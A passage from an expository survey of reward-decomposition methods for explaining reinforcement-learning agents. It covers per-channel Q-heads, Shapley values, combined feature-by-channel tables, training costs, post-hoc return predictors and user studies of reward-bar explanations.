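Someone deciding whether to delete the gold reward and retrain the agent needs the third row. The agent would switch to the treasure and lose only 1 point, which neither the Q-heads nor the Shapley values show.

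The outputs of HRA's heads are answers to the question in the second row. HRA leaves out the joint term, which is −8.1 for waiting, so its total for that action is 8.1 too high.

#### A penalty the agent avoids

The same calculation can show the effect of a penalty that the agent never expects to incur. Suppose a racing car can take a fast line, with 10 points of progress and 6 points of expected crash penalties, or a careful line, with 7 points of progress and no penalties. It takes the careful line, so its heads give 7 for progress and 0 for crashes. If crashes didn't count, the car would take the fast line and score 10. The Shapley values, calculated using a new policy for each set of rewards, are 8.5 for progress and −1.5 for crashes. The −1.5 is half of the 3 points of progress that the car gives up by taking the careful line.

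The reason for driving carefully can still be seen from the heads. The RDX comparing the careful line with the fast one gives −3 for progress and +6 for crashes, which explains the choice better than the Shapley values do. An engineer would miss the reason only if they looked at the chosen action's bars alone.

Shapley values that allow a new policy still don't measure how much a reward affects the choice of action. If the car earned 40 points for either line, like the delivery robot's reward for staying on duty, that channel would receive the full 40, although removing it would not change the car's choice. A channel can also have little influence because another outweighs it. In MacGlashan and colleagues' example, which resembles the case of treasure, the agent would move towards the outweighed channel's peak if the other channel disappeared.

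#### Explaining the task instead of the agent

The values of 5.5 and 4.5 depend only on the task. An HRA agent that waits forever would get the same two values as a drQ agent that takes the gold, because the calculation assumes the best possible agent in both cases.

Beechey and colleagues reject retraining for a similar reason when they hide features. A policy trained on fewer features may not resemble what the original agent would do without them, especially if the original policy was poor or wasn't learned from rewards. They also warn that training may fail to converge when the agent can't see the full state. When rewards are missing instead, the agent still sees the full state, so only the first problem applies.

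Retraining would also take a lot of computation. MacGlashan and colleagues' lunar lander has nine reward channels, which can be combined into 511 non-empty sets. Exact Shapley values would require an optimal policy for each set, and training might not find one.

### The policy stays fixed for the heads too

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* objects that Shapley values of a value function never evaluate a change in policy. The same objection applies to Q-heads, which don't show what the agent would learn to do if a reward were removed. MacGlashan and colleagues concede that Q-heads also don't show what it would learn to do if the weights changed.

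Suppose gold worth 10 points is one step to the agent's left and treasure worth 9 is three steps to its right, with a discount factor of 0.9. Either prize ends the episode. If the agent took one step right, it would turn back, because both prizes would then be two steps away, with the gold worth 9 after discounting and the treasure 8.1. The treasure head therefore gives 0 for both directions, which is correct for this policy. If the designer removed the gold head and let the agent act on the treasure head alone, the agent would have no reason to prefer either direction. An agent retrained on the treasure reward alone would go right, because the treasure is worth 7.29 points from the starting position.

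The objection is more serious for features than for rewards when someone wants to understand an agent already in use. A broken sensor can change the agent's next action, but removing a reward usually has no effect until the agent trains again, because a trained agent chooses actions using its learned Q-values and doesn't need to receive rewards. Q-heads therefore suit questions about the current agent, but a designer who plans to change the reward has to retrain the agent to see the result.

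### Features and rewards in one table

The two kinds of credit fit together because Shapley values are linear. If $\phi_i(Q_c)$ is feature *i*'s Shapley value for channel *c*'s Q-value, then

$$\phi_i(Q) = \sum_c w_c\, \phi_i(Q_c)$$

An engineer can tabulate each feature's contribution to every head, with a row for each feature and a column for each head. The sum across a row is the feature's contribution to the overall Q-value. By the efficiency axiom, the sum down a column is the head's weighted Q-value minus its average. This requires using the same states and the same way of hiding features for every head. Integrated gradients also work if every head uses the same baseline input.

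Suppose a delivery robot has two features, the distance to the customer and its battery charge, and two reward channels, payment for the parcel and battery use. For its current action, the Q-value is 9 for payment and −8 for battery use, compared with averages of 5 and −5. These sum to an overall Q-value of 1 and a baseline of 0.

| Feature | Parcel | Battery | Both channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | +3 | −1 | +2 |
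| Charge | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| Both features | +4 | −3 | +1 |

The customer is unusually far away, so the delivery pays more but uses more battery. The robot also has more charge than usual, so it is more likely to complete the delivery, but it drives faster and uses more energy.

An explanation by feature gives only the last column, +2 for distance and −1 for charge, without showing that the extra charge makes payment more likely. An explanation by channel gives only the bottom row, +4 for the parcel and −3 for the battery, and leaves out that charge accounts for most of the extra battery use.

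Both sets of totals together still don't determine the table. Distance could instead contribute +5 to the parcel and −3 to the battery, while charge contributes −1 to the parcel and 0 to the battery. The totals would be the same, but an engineer would now investigate why extra charge lowers the expected payment. With *n* features and *m* channels, (*n* − 1)(*m* − 1) cells can vary freely without changing the totals.

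A table can also help explain a puzzling Shapley value. In the small grid, the vertical coordinate's −0.5 is entirely in the moves column, because the goal is worth 10 points from every square. A table like this could help in a case like Patel and colleagues' video example, where two situations had the same most important features but different expected penalties.

Anderson and colleagues computed a saliency map for each channel, which also pairs features with rewards, but a table whose totals match the Q-value needs signed contributions. If charge contributes +1 to one channel and −2 to another, its total is −1, whereas maps showing only the sizes of the effects would suggest 3.

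#### BEERL

Terra, Inam and Fersman (2022) built such tables for three agents in *BEERL* (Both Ends Explanations for Reinforcement Learning). The two ends are the network's input and its separate reward outputs. One agent remotely adjusted the tilt of mobile-phone antennas, one balanced a pole on a cart, and one landed the simulated lunar lander.

The method applies the channel weights in a separate final step, so a user can inspect the contributions before or after weighting. The unweighted table shows which features affect each channel, and the weighted one shows how much those effects matter to the overall Q-value. For the pole-balancing agent, the researchers gave the cart's position a weight of 0.2 and the pole's angle a weight of 0.8. Most features contributed more to the position channel before weighting, but the angle channel dominated afterward.

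The lander's weights ranged from 0.03 to 100, which made the difference much larger. Many features affected the engine heads, but those contributions almost vanished after weighting. Once the lander was on the ground, the leg-contact inputs strongly affected the leg channels, as expected. In the weighted table, however, the largest contribution was from the lander's height to the position channel. An engineer who saw only the weighted table could easily overlook a fault in one of the engine heads.

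With eight features and seven channels, the lander's table has 56 cells for each action. Terra and colleagues therefore applied the idea of the MSX to individual cells. In one state, four cells were enough to justify firing the right engine instead of doing nothing. One was the contribution of horizontal position to the position channel. The other three were the contributions of horizontal position, vertical speed and contact by one leg to the velocity channel.

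Shapley values measure departures from each action's own average over the reference states, so differences between the two actions' cells leave out the difference between their averages. Firing the right engine had an average total Q-value about 2.6 points higher than doing nothing, and adding this lead back gives the full preference.

The researchers report that their explanation tables revealed biases among the reward channels, which they addressed by adjusting the weights. The tables were useful because they led to this change in the agent's design.

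Terra and colleagues also summarise each channel with a focus value, which measures how well its contributions match the designer's expectations. The designer rates from 0 to 1 how relevant each feature should be to each channel. In the lander, the velocity and angle channels scored only about 0.69 and 0.70, partly because the angle head relied less on rotation speed than the designer expected. A low score is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the agent is wrong, because the designer may have overlooked a useful feature. An agent that used that feature would score lower.

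The columns can also represent future time steps. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) splits a Q-value into the rewards expected at different future steps and computes saliency maps for individual steps. The maps show which parts of the screen affect a reward expected soon and which affect a later one. The paper suggests combining its split by time with a split by reward channel or future state. For the delivery robot, this could separate the features behind an immediate battery penalty from those behind a payment many steps away.

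## What the heads cost, and adding them after training

An agent that learns channel Q-values needs more network outputs than an ordinary agent, a reward that arrives in parts, and enough training for every head to learn its own forecast. The extra outputs add little computation. Most of the problems have come from the harder learning task, and researchers had to change their algorithms to stop it from making the agent perform worse. An engineer who can't accept that risk can leave the agent unchanged and train a separate predictor afterwards, but the predictor explains something slightly different.

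### Outputs and reward code

Suppose a network's last hidden layer has 256 units and the agent chooses among four actions. Each output has 256 weights and one bias, so one Q-value per action takes 4 × 257 = 1,028 parameters. With ten channels, the network has 40 outputs, which take 10,280 parameters. The extra 9,252 are about 14 percent of the parameters in a single hidden layer connecting 256 units to another 256.

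The increase is smaller when actions are continuous, because the action is an input and the network has only one output per channel. MacGlashan and colleagues used two hidden layers of 256 units. Their lander has nine reward channels and one for the randomness bonus, so its output layer has 2,570 parameters instead of the 257 for a single output. Giving each channel its own network, as Lu and colleagues did for their robot arm, adds far more parameters because it repeats the hidden layers too.

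The reward code can be a bigger obstacle. Gym, a standard collection of test environments, returns only the total reward, so MacGlashan and colleagues had to modify it to expose the parts. They dropped the contact-force penalty in two environments because its calculation had a compatibility problem with the simulator's latest release. An engineer who wants to train on old logs also needs the separate rewards, or enough recorded detail to recompute them.

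### Matching an ordinary agent

MacGlashan and colleagues started from soft actor-critic (SAC), a common algorithm for continuous actions. One network, the actor, picks the actions. Two others, the critics, estimate Q-values, and the actor learns to pick actions with high estimates. Their version, SAC-D, gives each critic one output per channel, trains each output on its own reward, and adds up the outputs to train the actor. Every update uses the actor to choose the next action, so SAC-D avoids HRA's mismatch between heads.

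This simple recipe, which they call SAC-D-Naive, did clearly worse than SAC. One cause was the way it used the two critics. An actor tends to find actions whose values a critic has overestimated, so SAC trains on the lower of the two estimates. The naive version took the lower estimate separately for each channel, which can be far too pessimistic:

| Source of the training target | Progress | Fuel | Total |
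|---|---|---|---|
| Critic A | 10 | −4 | 6 |
| Critic B | 7 | −2 | 5 |
| Lower estimate in each channel | 7 | −4 | 3 |
| All channels from the critic with the lower total | 7 | −2 | 5 |

Ordinary SAC would use 5 here. The naive version uses 3, a total that neither critic predicted. In general, with positive weights, adding up the lower estimates can never give more than the lower total:

$$\sum_c \min_j Q_c^{(j)} \;\le\; \min_j \sum_c Q_c^{(j)}$$

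where *j* stands for either critic. SAC-D instead compares the totals and takes every channel from the critic with the lower one. The actor exploits errors in the total, so the total is the right place to be cautious.

The other problem was conflict between heads in the shared layers. Suppose the crash head's error would shrink if a shared weight rose by 10, and the fuel head's error would shrink if it fell by 1. The average change is +4.5, which makes the fuel head worse. MacGlashan and colleagues borrowed a method called conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), which chooses a weight $w_i$ for each head's gradient by solving

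$$\min_{w}\; g_w^{\top} g_0 + c\,\lVert g_0\rVert\,\lVert g_w\rVert, \qquad g_w = \frac{1}{m+1}\sum_{i=1}^{m+1} w_i \nabla L_i$$

Here $L_i$ is the loss of head *i*, $g_0$ is the plain average of the gradients, *m* is the number of reward channels, and *c* is a constant they set to 0.5. The first term is large when the weighted gradient points the same way as $g_0$, so the solution puts little weight on a head that already dominates $g_0$. The aim is to improve the worst-off head as much as possible at each step. In their measurements, heads with larger errors did receive smaller weights.

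The experiments compared four algorithms on eight environments, with ten training runs each and scores scaled so that ordinary SAC averaged 1. With both changes, SAC-D scored slightly higher than SAC overall, although its scores varied more. With only the change to the critics, it matched SAC in most environments. The experiments kept the settings that other researchers had published for SAC, so the test was fairly strict. But seven of the eight environments have four reward channels or fewer, so the results are weak evidence about agents with dozens.

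On Bipedal Walker's obstacle course, SAC-D with CAGrad did significantly better than SAC. The researchers had collected experience and updated the networks on separate machines, so a difference in timing could have caused the gap. They repeated the comparison with one update per step, and SAC-D was still ahead after a million updates. Learning several forecasts may have helped the shared layers, but the researchers make no strong claim about when to expect this benefit.

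The heads also slow training. On the obstacle course, SAC made 174 updates per second, SAC-D made 142, and SAC-D with CAGrad made 26. At these speeds, a million updates take about 1.6, 2 and 10.7 hours respectively. Resolving the conflicts therefore slowed training far more than the heads did, although MacGlashan and colleagues used a general-purpose solver for CAGrad and expect that other solvers could be faster.

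#### The ant that seldom fails

Without CAGrad, SAC-D did much worse than ordinary SAC on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. MacGlashan and colleagues traced the failure to the way episodes end.

Even an untrained ant rarely fails badly enough to end an episode, so the agent's memory holds few examples of an ending. In those examples, every head's prediction is wrong, because the ant will receive no more reward for moving and no more penalty for using its motors. Suppose the forward head predicts 60 and the motor-cost head predicts −40, while an ordinary critic predicts their sum, 20. If the episode ends, the correct value for all three is 0, so the squared errors are 3,600 and 1,600 for the two heads and 400 for the ordinary critic. Such large, rare errors can disrupt the training of the shared layers.

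The researchers then trained both algorithms on a version of Ant that never ends early. Both improved, and the gap between them became much smaller, which is good evidence that rare endings caused the failure. The researchers only suggest that SAC coped better because errors cancel inside its single Q-value. CAGrad fixed the problem in the original environment, but they note that changing when episodes end or how the agent samples its memory might also fix it.

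### Critics with one head per reward

Later work on robots supports the view that conflict between channels matters more than the number of outputs. Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, modified proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for training simulated robots. PPO makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the critic expected. Their critic has one head per reward, so it supplies a separate expectation for each:

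$$\delta_c = r_c + \gamma V_c(s') - V_c(s)$$

where $V_c(s)$ is head *c*'s forecast for state *s*. Suppose that, with no discounting, a robot in a state worth 10 points of progress takes a step that earns 2 and reaches a state worth 9. The step was 1 point better than expected for progress. (PPO combines several such differences from later steps.) These numbers already amount to a small explanation by reward, but only for actions that the robot took.

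Each reward then proposes its own change to the actor, and some proposals conflict. Munn and colleagues separate task rewards, such as reaching a target speed, from regularisers, which are terms that discourage jerky or wasteful movement. If a regulariser's gradient, $g_i$, conflicts with a task gradient, $g_j$, they remove the conflicting part:

$$g_i \leftarrow g_i - \frac{g_i^{\top} g_j}{\lVert g_j\rVert^2}\, g_j$$

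For example, if the task gradient is (4, 0) and the regulariser's is (−1, 2), the regulariser's becomes (0, 2). This removes the component that opposes the task gradient and leaves the perpendicular component unchanged.

They tested this on 13 tasks from IsaacLab, a robot simulator, and on two families of humanoid tasks with extra goals, running and throwing. The table gives the average change in score relative to PPO, as a percentage of the mean of the two scores.

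| Change to PPO | IsaacLab | Running and throwing | All 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head per reward | +2.1% | −12.0% | +0.2% |
| Heads and conflict resolution, all rewards equal | +4.8% | −17.3% | +1.9% |
| Heads and conflict resolution, task rewards first | +4.6% | +41.2% | +9.5% |

The heads alone made almost no difference on average, and they lowered scores on the harder tasks. The full method beat PPO on 10 of the 13 IsaacLab tasks, and it tended to help most where more pairs of rewards conflicted. Its large average gain on the harder tasks came almost entirely from running, with a gain of 79.7 percent compared with 2.6 percent for throwing. Training took up to 54 percent longer, or about 47 extra minutes. As with SAC-D, nearly all of the extra time went into resolving conflicts.

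SAC-D uses CAGrad to resolve conflicts in how the critics learn, and the actor is still trained to increase the sum of the channels. Munn and colleagues resolve conflicts in how the actor learns, by ignoring a regulariser wherever it opposes the task. Their heads can still predict each reward correctly, but the robot no longer learns to maximise the plain sum of those predictions, so adding up the bars would overstate how much the regularisers shaped its behaviour.

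The evidence for separate heads is more favourable in image generation. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) trained a diffusion model, which produces a picture by removing noise in many small steps. A critic forecasts the final reward from the half-finished picture. They used three rewards at once, for matching the text, pleasing human viewers and showing the right objects, and compared a small head per reward with one head for all three.

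| Final score | Separate heads | One shared head | Trained on this reward alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the text | 0.290 | 0.280 | 0.343 |
| Human preference | 0.344 | 0.314 | 0.391 |
| Correct objects | 0.499 | 0.424 | 0.639 |

Separate heads scored higher than a shared head on every reward, probably because each could learn the scale of its own reward. Each score was still lower than when the model trained on that reward alone (last column), a drawback Liang and colleagues acknowledge. That drop comes from training on three rewards at once, since the model with a shared head lost even more. The comparison covers one image model and gives a single score per reward, so the evidence is encouraging but limited.

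### Agents that do not compare Q-values

For an agent that follows the greedy policy, the bars are parts of the Q-value that decides the action. The link is weaker in SAC, because the actor picks an action without using the critics, whose total only guided its earlier training. If the actor lags behind the critics, it may take one action while the heads' total favours another. The heads show which actions training has been pushing the actor towards, and these are usually but not always the ones it takes.

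With PPO, the link between the critic's estimates and the policy is even weaker, as MacGlashan and colleagues caution. The critic mainly provides a baseline for comparing actions. If it overrates a state by 5 points, every action taken there looks 5 points worse, and the order of the actions stays the same. A bar showing the critic's estimate can therefore be badly wrong without having affected the policy.

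Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common way to train language models, has no critic. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the algorithm uses each answer's reward minus the group's average to set how strongly to encourage that answer. Every word in an answer receives the same credit. No part of the system predicts reward, so there are no heads to read and no estimates for answers the model did not write.

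*Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what this loses. Two attempts at a simulated science experiment both score 0.4. In one, the model fails to gather all the materials, and in the other it gathers them but misreads the results. GRPO treats the attempts identically, so it can penalize the second attempt's successful gathering for the later mistake.

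Their method splits the reward without training any value heads. The model grades each of its own attempts from 1 to 5 on a fixed list of subtasks, and the reward $R_i$ of attempt *i* is divided in proportion to the grades:

$$r_{i,k} = R_i\,\frac{g_{i,k}-1}{\sum_{j}(g_{i,j}-1)}$$

where $g_{i,k}$ is the grade for subtask *k*. (If every grade is 1, the subtasks share the reward equally.) Suppose the second attempt gets a 5 for gathering and a 1 for interpretation, and the first attempt gets the reverse. The second attempt's shares are 0.4 and 0, and the average for each subtask is 0.2. Gathering is therefore 0.2 above average and interpretation 0.2 below.

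If both subtasks have equal weight, these two numbers cancel, and the attempt as a whole gets zero credit, just as in GRPO. The benefit comes from concentrating each subtask's credit around the turn that decided it, which the model also marks. Training then reinforces the text about gathering but not the text about the results.

Compared with GRPO, the method raised the best score by 11.5 points on the science tasks and 9.8 on a grid-navigation game. On two question-answering and research tasks, any difference was within the noise. The method also lets the model reflect on failed attempts and retry them, so not all of the gain over plain GRPO comes from the split. As explanations, the shares have the familiar weakness that they always add up to the reward the attempt received, whether or not the grades are fair.

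### Predicting channel returns for a finished controller

*CrystalBox* avoids all of these training problems by leaving the agent unchanged. Patel and colleagues designed it for controllers in computer networks, whose operators can't accept worse performance in exchange for explanations. The parts of the reward correspond to measures that operators already watch. The controllers also receive some reward at every step, which makes the totals easier to predict than in a game with a single reward at the end.

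The difficulty is that the outcome depends on future network conditions, which nobody can model well. Patel and colleagues therefore replay traces, which are records of how a connection's conditions changed over time. They run the finished controller through a trace, note each channel's reward at every step, and add up what followed:

$$\hat{Q}_c(s_t,a_t) = \sum_{k=0}^{T-t} \gamma^{k}\, r_{c,t+k}$$

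where *T* is the last step of the run. A neural network then learns to predict these sums from the state and the action. Each sum records what the controller went on to collect, so every channel describes the controller's actual policy, and none of the targets depends on another estimate that might be wrong.

If the controller chose every action, the data would contain almost nothing about the actions it rejects. Some runs therefore begin with an exploratory action and then follow the controller.

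The sums are noisy because the same choice may come just before a connection improves or collapses. To reduce the noise, the predictor takes the controller's internal representation of the state as input instead of the raw measurements. This makes learning easier but requires access to the controller's network.

#### Accuracy and speed

Patel and colleagues tested the method on two controllers. One chooses picture quality for a public video-streaming service. The other, Aurora, sets how fast a computer sends data, and is rewarded for throughput and penalized for delay and lost data. They compared the predictions with the rewards the controllers collected on traces not used to train the predictor.

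The alternatives estimated the same totals by simulation. One ran the controller on a random trace from the training data, and the other ran it on a trace from the group most similar to recent conditions. *CrystalBox* had the lowest error for all three channels of both controllers, whether or not the controller chose the action. It also took under 10 milliseconds, while the simulations took 50 to 250.

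Two details limit these results. The researchers compared each prediction with the outcome of one run, not with the average outcome, so part of the measured error is due to chance. In the extended version of the paper, Patel and colleagues also report that the differences between methods shrank when they included all the video traces, although the ranking of the methods stayed the same. Most of those connections were fast enough for the best picture, and a method can look accurate on them without being able to predict problems.

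The researchers tested this by raising an alert whenever a channel's predicted return crossed a threshold and checking whether the predicted event followed. *CrystalBox* caught most long stalls in the video with few false alarms, while the simulations caught none. The simulations caught more of the large changes in picture quality, but with more false alarms.

The predictor also helped to design a reward. A video controller was lowering picture quality even when the connection seemed good. *CrystalBox* compared the controller's choice with keeping the quality steady, and the stalling penalty, which had a weight of 100, usually accounted for the largest difference. With weights of 25 and 10, the controller lowered the quality less often in such situations, and stalling was less often the reason. This confirms the diagnosis but doesn't show that viewers were better off overall.

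Patel and colleagues make a weaker case against feature-based explanations, because they use LIME only in the two video situations described earlier. Their accuracy tests compare *CrystalBox* with other ways of predicting rewards, so they don't show how often a feature-based explanation would fail to answer an operator's question.

#### Training both together

The researchers also tried training the predictor alongside the data-sending controller by adding their losses, with the predictor's loss weighted at 0.01 to 0.5 times the controller's. With a low weight, the controller was nearly as good as one trained alone, but the predictor got worse. With a high weight, the controller got worse and the predictor still didn't improve.

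The researchers' explanation is that the predictor's target kept changing, because what an action will earn depends on the policy, and the policy changes throughout training. This fits the result, but it doesn't show that built-in heads are a bad idea, since SAC-D's heads also learn while the policy changes. SAC-D's actor learns from its heads, whereas this controller didn't use the predictor's output and only shared a network with it. The researchers also kept the controller's original training settings. The trial is a good reason to train this kind of predictor after the controller, but it provides little evidence about critics with several heads.

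### When the two kinds of estimate disagree

Built-in heads and a predictor added after training both produce one bar per reward, but they estimate different things. An agent that compares Q-values chooses its action using values formed from the heads' outputs. An added predictor estimates the rewards the policy will receive, and the agent doesn't use that estimate to choose actions.

Suppose a delivery robot goes around a crowd because its Q-heads greatly overestimate the cost of collisions. Going around is worth 3 points by either estimate. The estimates for cutting through are:

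| Estimate for cutting through | Payment | Collisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's own Q-heads | 6 | −5 | 1 |
| A predictor trained on replayed runs | 6 | −1 | 5 |

The Q-heads explain the robot's choice, since 1 is less than 3, but their estimates are wrong. The predictor correctly shows that the robot gives up 2 points by going around, but it can't explain why the robot does so. Its bars favour the route the robot rejected, so they can't be read as the robot's reasons.

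A predictor added after training doesn't guarantee a sound explanation. If the controller never computes a Q-value, it has no computed preference for the bars to match. The predictor can still forecast consequences accurately, and an operator can check its forecasts against later events. An engineer looking for the cause of a bad decision needs the agent's own heads. Comparing their bars with the predictor's could also show the engineer which channel the agent had misjudged, in this case collisions.

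### Splitting by time after training

Engineers can also add a way to split Q-values by time step to an agent that is already trained. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* gives the example of a drone that can fly down to collect four coins worth 1 point each, or up to a treasure worth 4. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-value is 3.52 for flying down and 3.26 for flying up. Over five steps, the 3.52 splits into 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.81. All of the 3.26 comes from the last step, so the drone prefers the coins only because they start arriving sooner.

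The method gives each action one output for each of the next *N* steps and one for everything later. With *N* at 40 and four actions, an output layer fed by 256 units would need 42,148 parameters, so a long forecast needs more parameters than a typical set of reward channels. A designer can reduce the number of outputs by grouping steps, for instance by covering 30 steps with six outputs of five steps each. However, splitting the reward by time step needs no access to the reward code, because it works on the total reward.

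The researchers applied it to trained DQN agents for three Atari games. A new network learned first from the old agent's stored experience and then from its own play, while imitating the old agent's choices. In one set of runs with *N* at 25, the new agents scored slightly higher than the old ones in all three games, for example 399 against 387 in Breakout. Training ran about 10 percent slower than for an ordinary DQN agent. The explanations apply to the new agent, which plays about as well as the old one, but they don't explain the old agent itself.

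*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* leaves the policy unchanged. Its method learns the expected total over the next step, the next two steps and so on, then subtracts neighbouring totals to find what each step contributes. In its test, a taxi had to collect and deliver a passenger before running out of fuel, and traffic sometimes delayed it. With 10 units of fuel, the forecast showed a likely pickup after four or five steps. With 9 units, it showed a stop for fuel first and a pickup from about step 18. An observer could use these forecasts to locate the policy's threshold for refuelling.

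The taxi's world is small enough to calculate the exact probability of each event. Over 10,000 episodes, the typical error in a forecast probability was at most about 0.02, both for the actions the taxi took and for those it rejected. The largest errors reached 0.28 for chosen actions and 0.78 for rejected ones. Comparing two actions requires a forecast for each, so a predictor with a very low average error can still occasionally be badly misleading about the action the agent did not take.

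## Whether the explanations help people

An explanation can add up exactly to an agent's preference and still give people the wrong idea of the agent. Few researchers check for this. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) note in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* that only 16 of the 74 papers surveyed by Milani and colleagues included a user study.

Studies have tested whether explanations help people predict an agent's next action, identify its goal or, in a few cases, find faults in its reasoning. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates predicting actions from identifying goals because an agent may take thousands of actions towards one goal, and someone who reviews them one at a time may miss it. Reward bars, which are charts of channel Q-values, have mainly helped people name an agent's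 priorities. Their effect on predicting actions is mixed, and none of the experiments below directly tested whether they help people find faults.

### Reward bars and saliency maps in one experiment

Anderson and colleagues compared the two kinds of explanation directly. Their agent controlled a tank and at each turn had to attack an object in one of four quadrants. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its allies were damaged. The 124 participants, recruited at Oregon State University, had never taken an AI course, and 97 of them had played strategy games for at least ten hours. In a two-hour session, they watched the agent make 14 decisions and predicted its target before seeing each one.

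Each of four groups of 30 to 32 people saw saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. The 24 reward bars showed six channels for each of the four possible actions. At the end, participants described in writing how the agent made decisions. The researchers gave 25 points for each of four basic ideas: that the agent acts consistently, maximises its score, attacks enemies instead of friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. They added a few points for subtler insights and deducted some for mistakes.

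The last column of the table, calculated from the published statistics, shows how much of the variation in scores each difference accounts for.

| Comparison | p-value | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Both explanations against none | 0.005 | 12% |
| Everyone who saw reward bars against everyone who did not | 0.012 | 5% |
| Everyone who saw saliency maps against everyone who did not | 0.086 | 2% |

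Only the group given both explanations scored significantly higher than the group given none. The statistics imply a gap of about 23 points, or three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is a substantial effect.

The experiment does not show that reward bars work better than saliency maps. The published tests never compare the bars-only group with the maps-only group, and the table includes the group that saw both explanations with the bars group in one row and with the maps group in the next. The scoring also favoured the bars. The tutorial introduced them as the AI's prediction of its future score, and participants earned 25 points for saying that the agent maximises its score. Of the 46 people who said so, 36 had seen the bars. This alone would raise the average score of those who saw bars by about 10 points relative to the others.

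The maps also differed between groups. In a longer analysis of the same experiment, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that people given both explanations could see up to four rows of maps, while people given only maps saw one. The combination's advantage may therefore come partly from the more detailed maps.

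### Predicting the next action

Participants made each prediction before seeing the explanation for that decision, so the predictions tested what they had learned from earlier explanations. Accuracy varied widely between decisions, and no group improved over the session. At four decisions, at least 75 percent of the people with no explanation predicted correctly. At three others, people with no explanation did best and people with both explanations did worst. At one decision, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and everyone who had only the reward bars predicted wrongly.

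The bars did seem to help people predict the agent's odd habit of ignoring enemy tanks unless there was no other enemy to attack. At all three decisions with an enemy tank, both groups with bars predicted better than both groups without them. None of the six channels covered damage to tanks, so people may have inferred the habit from the bars.

Dodge, Anderson and colleagues later wrote in *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (2021) that the bars had helped prediction more than the maps, although results were highly inconsistent in every group. According to the 2020 analysis, it remains unclear whether the bars helped prediction at all. The 2020 conclusion is better supported, since the benefit appeared at only a few decisions.

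How people reasoned may explain part of this. People who saw bars guessed the agent's move by imagining the next chart at about 3.4 of the 14 decisions on average, compared with 1.0 for people who saw only maps. People with bars alone also cited the current state of the game less often than any other group. They may have spent time on the chart that they needed for the game itself.

The bars also took more effort. Among people who saw an explanation, those with bars reported significantly higher mental demand on a standard workload questionnaire (p = 0.007), a difference of about half a standard deviation. At every decision, having both explanations added more time than the bars alone and the maps alone added in total. People with both hit the time limit 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined, and one of them called the maps and bars "confusing all around".

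*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a clearer benefit for prediction. Its method trains separate models of how different sources of reward influence an agent, without changing the agent's network. People without AI expertise predicted the agent's behaviour better with these explanations and preferred them to common alternatives. Since explanations based on rewards can help with prediction, the trouble with 24 bars may lie partly in how they present the information.

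### Naming an agent's priorities

The evidence for reward bars is stronger when people have to identify an agent's priorities. Septon and colleagues tested this in two online experiments that varied whether participants saw reward bars and how states were chosen for a summary of the agent's behaviour. Half of the participants saw states selected by a method called HIGHLIGHTS, which picks states where the choice of action makes a large difference to the Q-value. The other half saw randomly sampled states. Within each half, some people saw short videos, and others saw still images with reward bars.

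The first experiment had 127 participants after exclusions and four highway agents with different rewards. One agent earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping right. The second experiment had 159 participants and three Ms. Pac-Man agents that favoured normal pills, power pills or blue ghosts. For each pair of rewards, participants said which one the agent prioritised, or that it was indifferent.

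Reward bars significantly improved accuracy in both experiments, with p-values of 0.014 to 0.018 on the highway and below 0.001 in Ms. Pac-Man. HIGHLIGHTS alone helped only in Ms. Pac-Man, and adding it to the bars made no significant difference overall. The researchers give average accuracy for two agents whose top preferences were close together:

| What people saw | Highway agent that favoured speed | Ms. Pac-Man agent that favoured ghosts |
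|---|---|---|
| Random states | 18% | 12% |
| HIGHLIGHTS states | 26% | 30% |
| Random states with reward bars | 44% | 20% |
| HIGHLIGHTS states with reward bars | 55% | 31% |

The reward bars added 26 to 29 percentage points for the highway agent, but only 1 to 8 for the other agent. These are hard cases with wide margins of error, so they don't represent the average effect. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) reports that people with reward bars scored 60 percent of the maximum overall.

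The task suited the explanation unusually well, because participants had to rank named rewards and the chart showed a number for each one. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that this may be why the choice of states mattered so little. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* similarly warns that testing whether people can identify a goal is pointless if the explanation already describes it.

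High scores also don't show that the bars were accurate, because these agents had HRA heads, which can predict rewards that never arrive. In Ms. Pac-Man, the researchers determined each agent's preferences partly from its Q-values, so the correct answers and the chart shared a source. The highway agents also lost 3 points for crashing, but the chart had no bar for that penalty. The experiments do show that lay people can read reward bars well enough to identify most of a short list of priorities.

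Septon and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier experiment by three of the same researchers, in which saliency maps added little to HIGHLIGHTS summaries. The contrast is only indirect evidence in favour of reward bars, because the earlier maps appeared in videos and were harder to read.

#### Adding what would have happened

Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, paired the reward decomposition bars with videos from a method called COViz. COViz shows what the agent did next to what would have happened if it had taken its second-best action and then followed its usual policy for seven more steps. They used three of the highway agents and again asked participants which rewards each agent prioritized. In the first study, each of 115 people saw one type of explanation. In the second, 49 people each saw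 all three types that explained individual decisions.

| Explanation | Correct, first study | Correct, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of behaviour only | 31% | Not tested |
| COViz videos | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Reward bars and COViz videos | 64% | 63% |

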